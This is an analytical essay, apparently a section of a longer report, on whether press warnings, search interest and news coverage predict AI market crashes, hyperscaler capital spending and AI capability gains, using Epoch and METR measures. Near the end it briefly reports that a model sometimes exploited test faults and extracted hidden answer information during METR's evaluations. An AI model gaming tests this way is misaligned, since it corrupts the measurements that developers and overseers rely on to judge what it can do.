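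Part of this exaggeration may come from the language models. Few journalists write that a crash has a 20 per cent chance of happening in the next six months, so the models had to turn phrases such as "prices look stretched" into numbers, and they may have turned mild doubts into large probabilities. Editors also choose subjects because something might go wrong, so markets that seem fine get few articles. Either way, the level of the warnings is useless, but changes in it could still be informative if the exaggeration stays roughly constant.

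The researchers therefore looked at whether warnings were louder than usual. *研究：AI金融泡沫概率最高达97%* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, says that a crash followed every time the index rose above 40 to 50 per cent. But the report gives no time limit, and a crash will follow any reading if people wait long enough. It also doesn't say how many times the index rose that high. If there were five such rises, all followed by a crash, the true rate could still be as low as 55 per cent.

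The study depends on a single magazine, The Economist, which was sometimes wrong. In the 1860s, its leading articles became calmer as the danger grew. The language models were also trained on accounts of the crash of 2000 but not of whatever follows 2026, so the index may work less well on the present than it seems to on the past.

### What the figures measure

The news reports disagree on what the 74 per cent accuracy figure means. 中财网 describes it as the share of bubble periods in which the index picked up a signal. Techkoll's Swedish report, *Studie uppskattar risken för AI-bubbla till 97 procent* (2026), says the index was higher during a bubble than in a normal month in 74 per cent of comparisons, and in 94 per cent of those for the dot-com bubble.

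Techkoll's version is much more likely to be right. It describes the area under the curve, a standard measure for this kind of index. This is the probability that the index is higher in a randomly chosen bubble month than in a randomly chosen normal month, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The share of bubbles caught means little without the index level that triggers the alarm, because an alarm set low enough catches every bubble.

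This also explains why there are two figures for 2000. Sputnik reports that the model behind the 97 per cent figure had produced 92 per cent at the dot-com peak. Wilkins reports a probability of 94 per cent for the run-up to that crash, but this is probably the share of comparisons, mislabelled as a probability.

| Figure | What it most likely measures |
|---|---|
| 97% | One model's chance of an AI bubble, September 2026 |
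| 92% | The same model's chance of a bubble at the 2000 peak |
| About 40% | The other two models' chance of an AI bubble, September 2026 |
| 74% | How often the index was higher in a bubble month than in a normal one |
| 94% | The same, for the dot-com bubble only |
| 20% | Average chance of a collapse within six months implied by the articles |
| 5.7% | How often a collapse followed within six months |

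The 97 per cent comes from a dynamic factor model, which assumes that many series all reflect one hidden quantity that changes gradually, in this case the strength of the bubble, and estimates that quantity. The other two models used the same scores and gave about 40 per cent, so the headline figure depends more on the choice of model than on the articles. The finding that all three readings were high by historical standards is better supported than any one of the probabilities.

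The difference between 92 and 97 per cent is no reason to think that 2026 was more dangerous than 2000. When a model gives a probability of 97 per cent, it should be wrong three times in a hundred, and 22 bubbles are too few to check that.

It is also unclear how the index reaches 2026. Techkoll says the articles date from 1843 to 2013, and Sputnik reports that the researchers extended the index to September 2026, but neither explains how. Grotteria said in a statement that journalists are warning louder than usual "right now", which suggests that the researchers scored recent articles from somewhere. The Economist now publishes online articles and newsletters that have no equivalent in the printed magazine of 1995, and other newspapers may use stronger words. A change of source could therefore raise the index without any change in journalists' worries, much as Google's change of sampling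 method raised its figures for 2022. If the researchers extended the index with market data instead, the 2026 reading partly measures prices.

Finding a bubble also does not show that a crash is imminent. *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse* (Grotteria and Othen, 2026), an article on London Business School's website, told business leaders to prepare for an imminent crash. The newsletter article *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds* (The Intellectualist, 2026) rightly points out that none of the figures measures the chance of one. According to Techkoll, the researchers themselves caution that identifying a bubble is different from predicting when it will burst. If a bubble were certain to burst within three years, and equally likely to do so in each half-year, the chance of it bursting in the next half-year would be one in six, or about 17 per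 cent.

AI shares had already fallen a long way by the time the study made the news, so its reading for September can't show whether the index gives early warnings.

### Why most warnings are false

The rarity of crashes limits even a good signal. Take an invented one that goes off before 70 per cent of crashes, and also goes off in 20 per cent of the half-years that no crash follows. With a base rate of 5.7 per cent, 1,000 half-years would look like this:

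| | Crash follows | No crash follows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal on | 40 | 189 | 229 |
| Signal off | 17 | 754 | 771 |
| Total | 57 | 943 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 229 warnings (17 per cent) come before a crash, and the rest are false alarms. Still, the chance of a crash is three times the base rate when the signal is on, and about 2 per cent when it is off.

Catching more crashes would do little to make the warnings more reliable. If a signal caught every crash but had the same rate of false alarms, only 23 per cent of its warnings would be correct. Reducing false alarms would help much more.

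| False alarms, as a share of half-years without a crash | Chance of a crash when the signal is on |
|---|---|
| 20% | 17% |
| 10% | 30% |
| 5% | 46% |
| 1% | 81% |

The Economist index is probably weaker than the invented signal. If its readings follow bell curves of the same width in bubble months and normal months, a score of 74 per cent means that the average reading is about 0.9 standard deviations higher in bubble months. An alarm set to go off in 20 per cent of normal months would detect only 53 per cent of bubble months. If the alarm detected crashes equally well, the chance of a crash after an alarm would be about 14 per cent.

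A warning that is usually false can still be worth acting on. Suppose shares earn 5 per cent in an ordinary half-year and lose 40 per cent in a crash. At the base rate of crashes, holding them earns 2.4 per cent on average. When the invented signal is on, holding them loses about 2.9 per cent on average, so selling makes sense even though a crash probably won't come. The same signal may not justify cancelling a data centre, because cancelling may cost a company far more than an investor loses by missing half a year of gains.

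The calculation also depends on numbers that nobody knows precisely. If a signal caught 15 of 22 past bubbles, its observed success rate would be 68 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 47 to 84 per cent. Researchers who choose the alarm level after seeing which bubbles it catches will also overestimate the signal's success rate.

### Words against prices

Investors often explain away high prices, and measuring language might detect their explanations. *Mining the Web for the Voice of the Herd* (2012) argues that people ignore price warnings because they believe a story about why the old ways of valuing shares no longer apply. In the dot-com boom the story was the "new economy", and before 2007 it was low interest rates. The study found that financial writers' language converged on a common view shortly before the 2007 crash. But it examined only one crash, and it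 describes the shifts in language as tracking the market, so the language may have added no information beyond prices.

As with searches, the fair test is whether adding words to forecasts based on prices alone improves them out of sample. *Bubbles Talk* (Chen, Bredin and Potì, 2023) comes closest to this test. It reduces market news to a small number of features suggested by theories of how bubbles form, and adds them to models that predict bubbles. The models with news did better out of sample than those without it, which is the best evidence that words help prediction. But these models predict bubbles, and a model can become better at recognising that a boom is under way without becoming better at forecasting its last month.

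Economic historians in Belfast built another index of speculation from historical text in 2025. When central banks lowered interest rates, speculation increased, but the effect became statistically significant only after 33 months. Banking crises became much more likely after several years of high speculation. The index could help a regulator decide how much capital banks should hold, but it is far too slow to predict when share prices will fall.

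The Hyped Log-Periodic Power Law model combines the physicists' model from earlier with the Hype Index, which measures companies' share of news coverage. It uses price patterns and the tone and amount of news coverage to label periods as bubbles, then trains a neural network to recognise them. In simulated trading of American shares from 2018 to 2024, it earned about 34 per cent a year. But because the labels already include the hype data, reproducing them well shows only that the network can learn the researchers' definition of a bubble. American shares also more than doubled over those years. Running the same program without the news data would show how much of the profit came from hype.

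The Economist index also forecast returns well. 中财网 reports that it reduced the error in forecasts of the Nasdaq's return over the next 12 months by 11 per cent, and Techkoll adds that high readings tended to come before low returns over one to two years. If the 11 per cent refers to the typical size of an error, the out-of-sample R² would be about 21 per cent (1 − 0.89²). Campbell and Thompson considered 2 per cent good. A result ten times as high is probably due in large part to the dot-com crash, which dominates the Nasdaq's history and which the index identifies unusually well. Repeating the test without the years from 1998 to 2002 would show how much of the improvement remains.

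Attention would be most useful to someone who already knows that prices have soared and wants to know which booms will crash. Crashes are easier to predict in that case because the base rate is about 50 per cent instead of 5.7 per cent. But a signal also goes off more often during booms, including those that don't crash. A signal that went off in 90 per cent of the booms that crashed and 80 per cent of the others would raise the estimated chance of a crash only from 50 to 53 per cent.

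There have also been too few booms to identify a moderately good signal. Suppose press warnings had been unusually loud in 14 of the 21 American industry booms that crashed and in 9 of the 19 that didn't. That difference would be useful if it were real, but chance alone would produce one at least that large about one time in five. For the difference to be statistically significant by the usual standard, warnings would have to have been loud in about 17 of the 21 booms that crashed and still only 9 of the 19 that didn't. Finding those 40 booms took about 90 years of American share prices.

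## Attention as a guide to AI investment

"AI investment" can mean AI companies' share prices, the money venture capitalists put into AI start-ups, or capital spending by companies that build data centres. These respond to news at very different speeds, so attention might help forecast one but not the others.

### Shares, funding and spending since ChatGPT

The table starts at the end of 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

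| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq Composite, year end | 10,466 | 15,011 | 19,311 | 23,242 | 24,187 (4 December) |
| Venture funding for AI companies, $ billion | 46 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 240 (January to March) |
| Capital spending by four cloud companies, $ billion | 159 | 154 | 241 | 416 | 515 (January to September) |

The latest Nasdaq figure comes from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). The funding figures are rounded counts from Crunchbase, which tracks investment in start-ups. The spending figures cover Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, the biggest "hyperscalers" (companies that run very large data centres). They come from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* and, for 2026, from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026).

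Public attention to AI jumped within weeks of ChatGPT's release. The Nasdaq rose 43 per cent in 2023, but capital spending fell slightly, partly because Amazon was building fewer warehouses, and venture funding barely changed. Capital spending and venture funding both rose sharply in 2024. At the start of the boom, then, attention rose first, followed by share prices, and real investment about a year later. This is only one case, though, and search data added little to what people could learn by trying the chatbot.

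The jump in venture funding in early 2026 is weaker evidence of general enthusiasm than it seems. OpenAI alone raised about half of the total, and two of its main investors, Amazon and Nvidia, also sell it computing power and chips.

Spending totals also depend on definitions. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) put the four companies' spending in 2025 at $359 billion, $57 billion less than the figure in the table. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, points out that companies define capital spending differently. Microsoft includes some leased equipment, for example, while Google's parent company, Alphabet, counts only what it has paid for in cash. Epoch built a consistent series from company filings and found that spending by the four companies and Oracle grew by about 72 per cent a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025.

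AI shares do not all move together, so no single index of attention to AI could have predicted the 2026 returns of both the hyperscalers and their suppliers. Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025) reported that the average correlation between the share prices of the big AI hyperscalers fell from 80 to 20 per cent between June and December 2025. Barron's' *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates* (2026) reported that by late August 2026, five companies that supply the hyperscalers had returned an average of 100 per cent since January, while five hyperscalers had lost an average of 3.6 per cent.

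### Searches for "AI bubble"

Mora-López and colleagues found that public interest in generative AI weakened in mid-2023 and then grew again. Share prices, funding and spending were growing too, so searches for "AI" would closely match any of them on a chart, as they would anything else that rose steadily over those years. Searches for "AI bubble" are more interesting because they rose suddenly and suggest worry as well as curiosity.

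American searches for "AI bubble" peaked in early November 2025. Reed's *AI Interest Soars Amidst Bubble Fears* cites figures from the financial website Finbold, which put the search index at 100 that week and 84 by mid-month, up 950 per cent over the year. The article dates the index of 8 to "eight years ago", probably a mistake for one year, since a rise from 8 to 84 is exactly 950 per cent. Because Google rounds the index to whole numbers, the true increase could have been from about 880 to 1,030 per cent.

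Capital spending kept growing quickly in the year after that peak. *Follow the CAPEX* (2025), an earlier count from Fitzgerald's website, Platformonomics, gives the starting point.

| Quarter | Spending by the four companies | Change on a year earlier | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | $114 billion | +76% | Platformonomics |
| October to December 2025 | $128 billion | +65% | Platformonomics |
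| January to March 2026 | $133 billion | +72% | Platformonomics |
| April to June 2026 | about $172 billion | about +78% | Platformonomics |
| July to September 2026 | $210 billion | +84% | Fitzgerald |

Anyone who had taken the searches as a sign that companies would soon spend less would have been badly wrong.

The result for shares was closer to even. The Nasdaq set a record on 29 October 2025, then fell about 8 per cent by 20 November, so searches peaked during a modest fall, not before it. The index recovered and reached around 26,000 in the spring of 2026 (Rapley, 2026, *Tech stocks crash points to wider AI panic*), about 10 per cent above its level in early November 2025. By 20 November 2026 it was back to roughly where it had been a year earlier. Someone who sold when searches peaked would have missed both the gain and the later fall, and earned some interest in the meantime.

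Worry about a bubble was still widespread in the summer. In a poll by the news platform Haystack News, 55 per cent of more than 4,100 respondents said they were "very concerned" about an AI bubble (Wilkins, 2026, *Americans Increasingly Alarmed About Tech Industry's Looming AI Bubble*). Wilkins wrote about the poll two days after a sell-off on 23 June erased nearly $1 trillion of market value. If the platform's users chose whether to answer, the respondents may have been more worried than most people.

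### Shares fell before searches surged

In the autumn of 2026, AI shares fell well before Americans rushed to search for news of the fall.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late October | Alphabet loses nearly $500 billion of market value in a week after its results |
| 2 November | The Nasdaq-100, an index of the largest companies on the exchange, enters its third correction of the year |
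| 5 November | The S&P 500 falls 4.4 per cent |
| 20 November | The Nasdaq Composite falls 5.28 per cent and Nvidia falls 14 per cent |
| 21 November | Americans search for the Nasdaq's drop more than 100,000 times |
| 27 November | The Nasdaq Composite rises 2.31 per cent and ends the week higher |
| 4 December | The Nasdaq Composite falls 2.37 per cent and Nvidia falls 7.81 per cent |

A correction is a fall of at least 10 per cent from a recent peak. MarketWatch's *Nasdaq-100 tumbles into its third correction this year as AI worries mount* (2026) traced the index's November correction to a slide in October and quoted a strategist who said that investors were questioning their assumptions about AI. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) linked the fall on 5 November to the midterm elections, in which voters backed limits on data centres. Inquisitr's *S&P 500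 and Dow enter correction as AI stocks sell off* (2026) reported that the fall on 20 November wiped out the Nasdaq's gains for the year.

The top American search the next day was "nasdaq composite index drop 2026", according to EconoTimes' *Nasdaq Composite search leads US Google Trends daily counts* (2026). Nobody would search for that before a drop, so the drop came first. In South Korea, "AI bubble" tied for the top search that day, with more than 2,000 searches. These single-day counts can't show whether searches for more general phrases had been rising slowly beforehand, but a daily series from September onwards would.

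The surge would have been a bad signal to sell. It came on a Saturday, when the exchanges were closed, and Reuters reported in *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026) that the Nasdaq ended the following week at 24,130. That was at least 3.8 per cent above its close on 20 November, although the index was still heading for its worst November since 2008. One week proves little, but a partial rebound is what we would expect from research on price pressure when frightened people sell at the same time.

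Capital spending had not visibly reacted by early December. The latest figures run through September, and the companies will not report on the last quarter of the year until early 2027.

### Hot markets and start-up funding

Research on venture capital gives better evidence that enthusiasm affects investment. Paul Gompers and Josh Lerner found in 2000 that when the money going into venture funds doubled, the funds paid between 7 and 21 per cent more for similar start-ups. Start-ups funded at the higher valuations were no more successful later, so the higher prices apparently resulted from the extra money rather than better prospects.

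Venture investors also respond to share prices. Gompers, Lerner and two colleagues reported in 2008 that when the stock market became more favourable to an industry, the funds with the most experience in it increased their investment most. Their later investments did not do significantly worse, so they may have been reacting to real opportunities. Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf reported in 2013 that start-ups first funded in hot markets were more likely to go bankrupt, but those that went public were valued more highly and had more patents. Investors in hot markets seem to fund riskier experiments as well as bad ideas.

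There is less evidence about the press. In 2013, Antoaneta Petkova, Violina Rindova and Anil Gupta linked trade press coverage of young technology companies to larger amounts of venture funding. But a company with a good product will attract both reporters and investors, so the coverage may not have caused the funding. Investors also usually agree a deal weeks or months before the company announces it, so an article that appears before the announcement may have been written after the deal. A careful test would use signing dates rather than announcement dates.

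Some researchers have looked for warnings of bubbles in scientific publishing, which ought to change earlier than newspaper coverage. Chelikavada and Bennett (2025), in *Examining the Relationship between Scientific Publishing Activity and Hype-Driven Financial Bubbles*, compared the dot-com era (1994 to 2001) with the AI era (2017 to 2024). They started from highly cited papers, added the papers that cited them and the papers that cited those, and mapped which scientists cited each other each year. They then compared how tightly connected the scientists were, and how often they worked together, with monthly share indices and data on companies going public.

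The dot-com patterns did not carry over to AI, although a subset of AI scientists published in ways that resembled the earlier era. Chelikavada and Bennett concluded that AI was either a new kind of bubble or not a bubble, which leaves nearly every outcome possible. Their programs had only one completed bubble to learn from, so they could not separate features typical of bubbles from those peculiar to the 1990s.

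Their sample is also limited, because the database let them collect at most 200 citing papers for each paper. They argue that this hardly matters because only 1 or 2 per cent of papers ever receive 100 citations, but they deliberately began with the most influential papers, which are the ones that exceed 200. Tens of thousands of papers cite the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, so a sample of 200 would be a poor measure of how fast interest in it grew.

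### From attention to data centres

Attention could affect capital spending through share prices. If excited investors push up a company's share price, it can raise more money by selling new shares. Malcolm Baker, Jeremy Stein and Jeffrey Wurgler found in 2003 that spending by the companies most dependent on selling shares was almost three times as sensitive to share prices as spending by the least dependent. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have mostly paid for their data centres with cash from their existing businesses, so this link should be weak for them and stronger for smaller data-centre companies such as CoreWeave.

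Among the largest technology companies, spending plans have recently affected share prices, rather than the reverse. In July 2026, Alphabet raised its spending plan for the year to as much as $205 billion, and its shares fell 7 per cent the next day, Barron's reported. They fell heavily again after its October results. Yet Alphabet kept its 2026 plan and said that spending would increase significantly in 2027. Its case suggests that falling share prices have little influence on spending over a few months.

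Rivalry is one reason the companies keep investing. Analysts at Goldman Sachs argued in the spring that fear of missing out had outweighed poor share prices, according to QOSHE's *‘FOMO has proven a stronger incentive than poor stock performance’* (2026), a partial copy of a Fortune article. Each company worries that customers will go elsewhere if it runs short of computing power. Public attention could add to this fear, since ChatGPT's sudden fame in 2023 showed Google what it might lose. But executives already watch what their rivals build and sell, and they would learn little more from search data.

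Borrowing is the newest route, and it could become the most important. Epoch AI calculated that capital spending by the four companies and Oracle was growing by about 70 per cent a year, while the cash their businesses brought in was growing by 23 per cent. On those trends, spending would overtake incoming cash in about the third quarter of 2026. Fitzgerald's figures are consistent with this. The four companies' free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. In the latest quarter it was negative for Amazon, Google and Meta.

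A company that spends more than it brings in has to use its savings, borrow or sell shares, and lenders' opinions then start to matter. Most bond investors are professionals who read company accounts, so public searches are unlikely to influence them directly, but a long fall in AI shares might well influence them.

### Why spending responds slowly

If attention to AI collapsed tomorrow, much of next year's spending would still go ahead because companies have already signed the contracts. At the end of September 2026, Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, more than four times its planned capital spending for the year. These commitments run over several years and include non-capital spending such as energy, but they still leave the company much less room to change its plans.

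Construction also takes years. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2025), a review of 2024 spending, describes long waits for permits, building work and grid connections, and says that the spending in any one year has been in process for several years. Meta has agreed to rent data centres in Texas from 2028 and in Louisiana from 2029.

Servers are easier to cut back than buildings. About 65 per cent of Google's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, and the rest on data centres. A hypothetical company plans to spend $200 billion next year in those proportions. If it can cancel half of its server orders but none of its building work, it can cut at most $65 billion. Cancelling half of that would reduce its total spending by only 16 per cent.

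Spending can also fall for reasons unrelated to mood. In October, Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering data-centre capacity. A researcher who saw spending slow after the November sell-off might wrongly blame the sell-off instead of the delays.

Borrowing could make companies' response to a weak stock market slow at first and then sudden. A company with plenty of cash can ignore a few bad months in the market, but one that has to borrow every quarter can do so only until lenders ask for much higher interest or stop lending.

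### How far the forecasts missed

Analysts have underestimated capital spending throughout the boom. Goldman Sachs found that analysts' forecasts at the start of both 2024 and 2025 implied growth of about 20 per cent. Fortune (2025) reported that in October 2025 JPMorgan analysts expected growth of about 30 per cent in 2026. The table compares these forecasts with growth calculated from Vanguard's totals and the companies' latest plans for 2026. It also compares them with a crude rule that each year's growth will equal the previous year's.

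| Year | Analysts' forecast | Same growth as the year before | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | +20% | −3% | +56% |
| 2025 | +20% | +56% | +73% |
| 2026 | +30% | +73% | +73% to +78%, if plans hold |

The analysts were wrong by about 45 percentage points a year on average, and the crude rule by about 26. It is easy to pick a rule that works once the results are in, and this one will fail badly in the year the boom ends. But Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* made a similar forecast in advance. It extended the trend and got $770 billion for the four companies and Oracle in 2026, more than companies and analysts then expected. In August, Barron's figures for the same five companies added up to about $799 billion.

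The analysts also made larger errors when they forecast further ahead. Barron's calculated that their average forecast for the five companies' spending in the 2027 financial year has risen by 183 per cent since they first made it, compared with a normal revision of 33 per cent over the past decade. The forecast for Alphabet alone rose from $82 billion to $301 billion.

The crude rule's one big failure was in 2024, when spending took off after a flat year. Searches for AI had already soared in 2023, so attention might have helped predict that turning point. But a forecaster relying on searches would also have had to interpret the surge in "AI bubble" searches in late 2025, which was misleading if read as a warning.

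### Plans, orders, revenue and credit

The usual inputs to a spending forecast are closer to the spending decision than searches are, and the most direct is what the companies say they will spend. In January 2026 the four companies' plans for the year totalled a little over $640 billion. By October the total had risen to between $720 billion and $740 billion, so the January figure was about 12 per cent too low. The analysts' error was much larger, although the companies had a few more months of information by January. For 2027 the companies have so far promised only that spending will rise a lot, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely.

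Suppliers' orders are a useful check on those plans. In its 2025 financial year, Arista Networks, which makes networking equipment, made about 42 per cent of its sales to Microsoft and Meta. Chip makers' accounts are also useful, though they are sometimes late. According to Xinhua, Nvidia's shares fell on 4 December 2026 partly because of a report that it would file its quarterly accounts late.

AI companies' revenue shows whether customers will pay for what the hyperscalers are building. In August, Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the Wharton School, told Barron's that the growth in OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue made worries about AI spending look overblown. By the end of November, OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 per cent below its target for the quarter. Two flat months at one company are a small sample,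 but they are more direct evidence of the hyperscalers' future income than searches for "AI bubble" are.

Credit conditions now matter more than they did in 2023. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, called the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when suppliers fund their customers, as Amazon and Nvidia did with OpenAI. The Bank warned that this financing made trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to others.

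The Bank of England expects the hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank estimated their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion, and said these could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue.

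Like newspaper warnings in earlier booms, the Bank's warnings are a poor guide to when prices will fall. A year earlier, it had given a similar warning about stretched valuations among AI companies and risky lending, as The Standard's *Bank of England sees greater financial risks from AI and lending* reported. AI shares then rose for several months before they fell. Still, the Bank's report gives the amounts the companies owe and the kinds of lender they owe them to, which a forecaster can combine with interest rates to estimate how much more the companies can afford to borrow.

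Interest rates are rising for reasons that have little to do with hype. The Bank pointed to higher energy prices after the conflict in the Middle East, and at the start of December investors put the chance of an American rate rise that month at about 95 per cent. A forecast that relied on public attention would miss the rise in rates and its causes.

### Testing whether attention helps

There appears to be no published test of whether searches or news coverage improve forecasts of AI capital spending. The obvious version would work like this:

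1. For each company and quarter, collect what a forecaster knew at the time: the company's plans, its recent spending growth, its cash flow and its borrowing costs.
2. Use these to forecast spending over the next four quarters, fitting the model only to earlier data.
3. Repeat the forecast with a measure of attention added, such as the average of several downloads of the search index for "AI".
4. Compare the squared errors, as Campbell and Thompson did for share returns. The benchmark would be the forecast from step 2 instead of a simple average.

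The definition of spending has to stay the same throughout, because switching from the narrower count of 2025 spending to the wider one partway through would create a 16 per cent jump due only to the change in definition.

A simpler version would test whether attention predicts the analysts' errors. If analysts already use all the information in search data, their errors should be unrelated to it. The three errors in the table above were about 36, 53 and 45 percentage points, all in the same direction. American searches for "AI bubble" rose about tenfold over the year to November 2025. Such a large change in searches is unlikely to explain errors that stayed fairly similar, and a forecaster could have done better by adding 45 points to the analysts' figure every year.

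The main difficulty is the shortage of data. Spending figures cover 16 quarters since ChatGPT's release, but forecasts for a whole year overlap, so they amount to about four separate results. The four companies also copy each other, so they provide far fewer than four independent cases. Researchers could add older booms, such as telephone networks in the 1990s, using counts of newspaper articles in place of searches. They could also study listed Bitcoin mining companies, which spend heavily on machines and whose whole history is covered by search data.

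It would be easier to test whether search interest predicts venture funding, because investors back start-ups in hundreds of fields, from batteries to gene therapy, and interest in each rises and falls at different times. A researcher could check whether a jump in searches for one field comes before a rise in its funding relative to other fields, after allowing for share prices in the same industry.

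Even a good test on past data might not apply to the next few years, because the data come mostly from a time when the largest companies did not depend on lenders.

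## Attention as a guide to AI capability timelines

A capability timeline is a forecast of when AI systems will be able to do a given kind of work, such as everything a software engineer does. Each summer from 2023 to 2025, many commentators took waning interest or a disappointing product as a sign that AI had stalled. These signs were a poor guide to progress over the following year, which was slow after the summer of 2023, very fast after August 2024, and fairly fast after August 2025.

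### Measuring what AI can do

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines at least four test results, from a pool of more than three dozen tests, into a single score for each model. It estimates how hard each test is so that models can be compared even if they took different ones. Globaia, a website that charts the index, notes that the units are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch recalculates the whole index as it adds models, which can shift older scores by a few points.

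METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures the length of task a model can complete. The method, from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, works like this:

1. Pay skilled people to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and record how long they take.
2. Run the model several times on each task.
3. Fit a curve that gives the model's chance of success at each task length.
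4. Find the length at which that chance is 50 per cent. This is the model's time horizon.

A model that completes 80 per cent of 15-minute tasks, 50 per cent of two-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 16-hour tasks has a horizon of two hours. The two hours are the time a person would need, and the model usually finishes much sooner. METR compares the people it times to new hires, who know little about the project, so an experienced employee might need less time.

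FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch's set of extremely hard mathematics problems. Epoch launched it in July 2025, so it can only be used for the most recent of the three summers.

### Three summers of doubt

In July 2023 newspapers reported that visits to ChatGPT's website had fallen for the first time, by about 10 per cent in June. The fall was part of the dip that Mora-López and colleagues suspected was due to student holidays.

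In August 2024, technology shares fell sharply, The Economist wrote that AI was losing its hype, and Gartner placed generative AI past its peak. The change was mainly in tone, as the amount of coverage was still growing overall.

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and many users found it little better than the models they already had. The New Yorker asked in a headline what would happen if AI didn't get much better than this. Attention did not fall this time either, and searches for "AI bubble" rose until early November. Of the three episodes, only the one in 2023 came with a clear drop in interest, so a forecaster watching for falling searches would probably have missed the other two.

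The table compares the best model available each August with the best a year later, using scores from Epoch AI and time horizons from METR (2026).

| Start | Epoch index | A year later | Gain | Time horizon | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | 126.2 | 130.0 | 3.8 | 3.5 minutes | about 5 minutes |
| August 2024 | 130.0 | 150.0 | 20.0 | about 5 minutes | 214 minutes |
| August 2025 | 150.0 | 162.5 | 12.5 | 214 minutes | about 12 hours or more |

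The five-minute figure is for GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher on Epoch's index, so the best model's horizon in August 2024 was probably somewhat longer. The 12-hour figure, from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, is for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

The sceptics of 2023 were right that the next year would be slow, at least for the best models. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year, longer than any model since, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted about three and a half months. But the cost of a given ability kept falling. By July 2024, OpenAI's small and cheap GPT-4o mini scored slightly higher than GPT-4 had at its release. The fall in ChatGPT's traffic gave no reason to expect a slow year, since students' summer holidays don't affect how soon OpenAI's competitors can train a better model.

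When commentators said in August 2024 that AI progress had stalled, it was already speeding up or about to. On 12 September OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Since then the best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this ability. Epoch AI later dated the acceleration in its index to April 2024 and a similar one in METR's time horizons to October 2024.

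A forecaster who ignored the press in August 2024 and extended the index's trend would also have been wrong. At 6 points a year, the best score would have been 136 by August 2025, but it was 150. The acceleration came from a new way of training models, and the people who knew most about it worked at the companies developing it.

GPT-5 disappointed people partly because they compared its gain with GPT-4's. It scored 2.5 points more on the index than the best model already available, whereas GPT-4 had scored about 7 points more than GPT-3.5. But companies now release new models much more often, so each improvement is smaller. From o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, thirteen reasoning models in turn set a record on the index, with an average gain of 2.2 points, slightly less than GPT-5's.

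Results over the next year also showed no sign of a stall. In January 2026 METR estimated that time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, horizons would have grown from GPT-5's 214 minutes to about 9 hours by the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which reached 12 hours. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from about 5 per cent at the benchmark's launch to 97.6 per cent in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

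### What three episodes can show

Even a perfect record over three episodes would be weak evidence. If half of all years are slow, three gloomy summers in a row would all be followed by slow years one time in eight by chance.

There is also no comparison period. The twelve-month periods after August 2023, August 2024 and August 2025 run one after another, so every month in those three years came within a year of one of these episodes. We therefore can't tell whether AI would have improved faster or more slowly without them. A better test would count gloomy articles every month and check whether the count helps predict the next year's gain after accounting for the previous year's gain, but three years of data would provide only about three independent results.

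Measures of AI capability are imperfect. When METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, GPT-4's time horizon fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes and GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes, so GPT-5's horizon went from about 26 times GPT-4's to about 61 times. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest.

Recent models also cheat. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes exploited faults in the test or extracted hidden information about the answers. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted these attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR does not consider any of these figures robust, and warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The time horizon is therefore much less useful for judging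 the year after August 2025 than the year before.

Tests may also favour the skills that companies train for. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures of capability. The exception, WeirdML, gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on. Epoch adds that it has only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change in trend.

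### Attention follows releases

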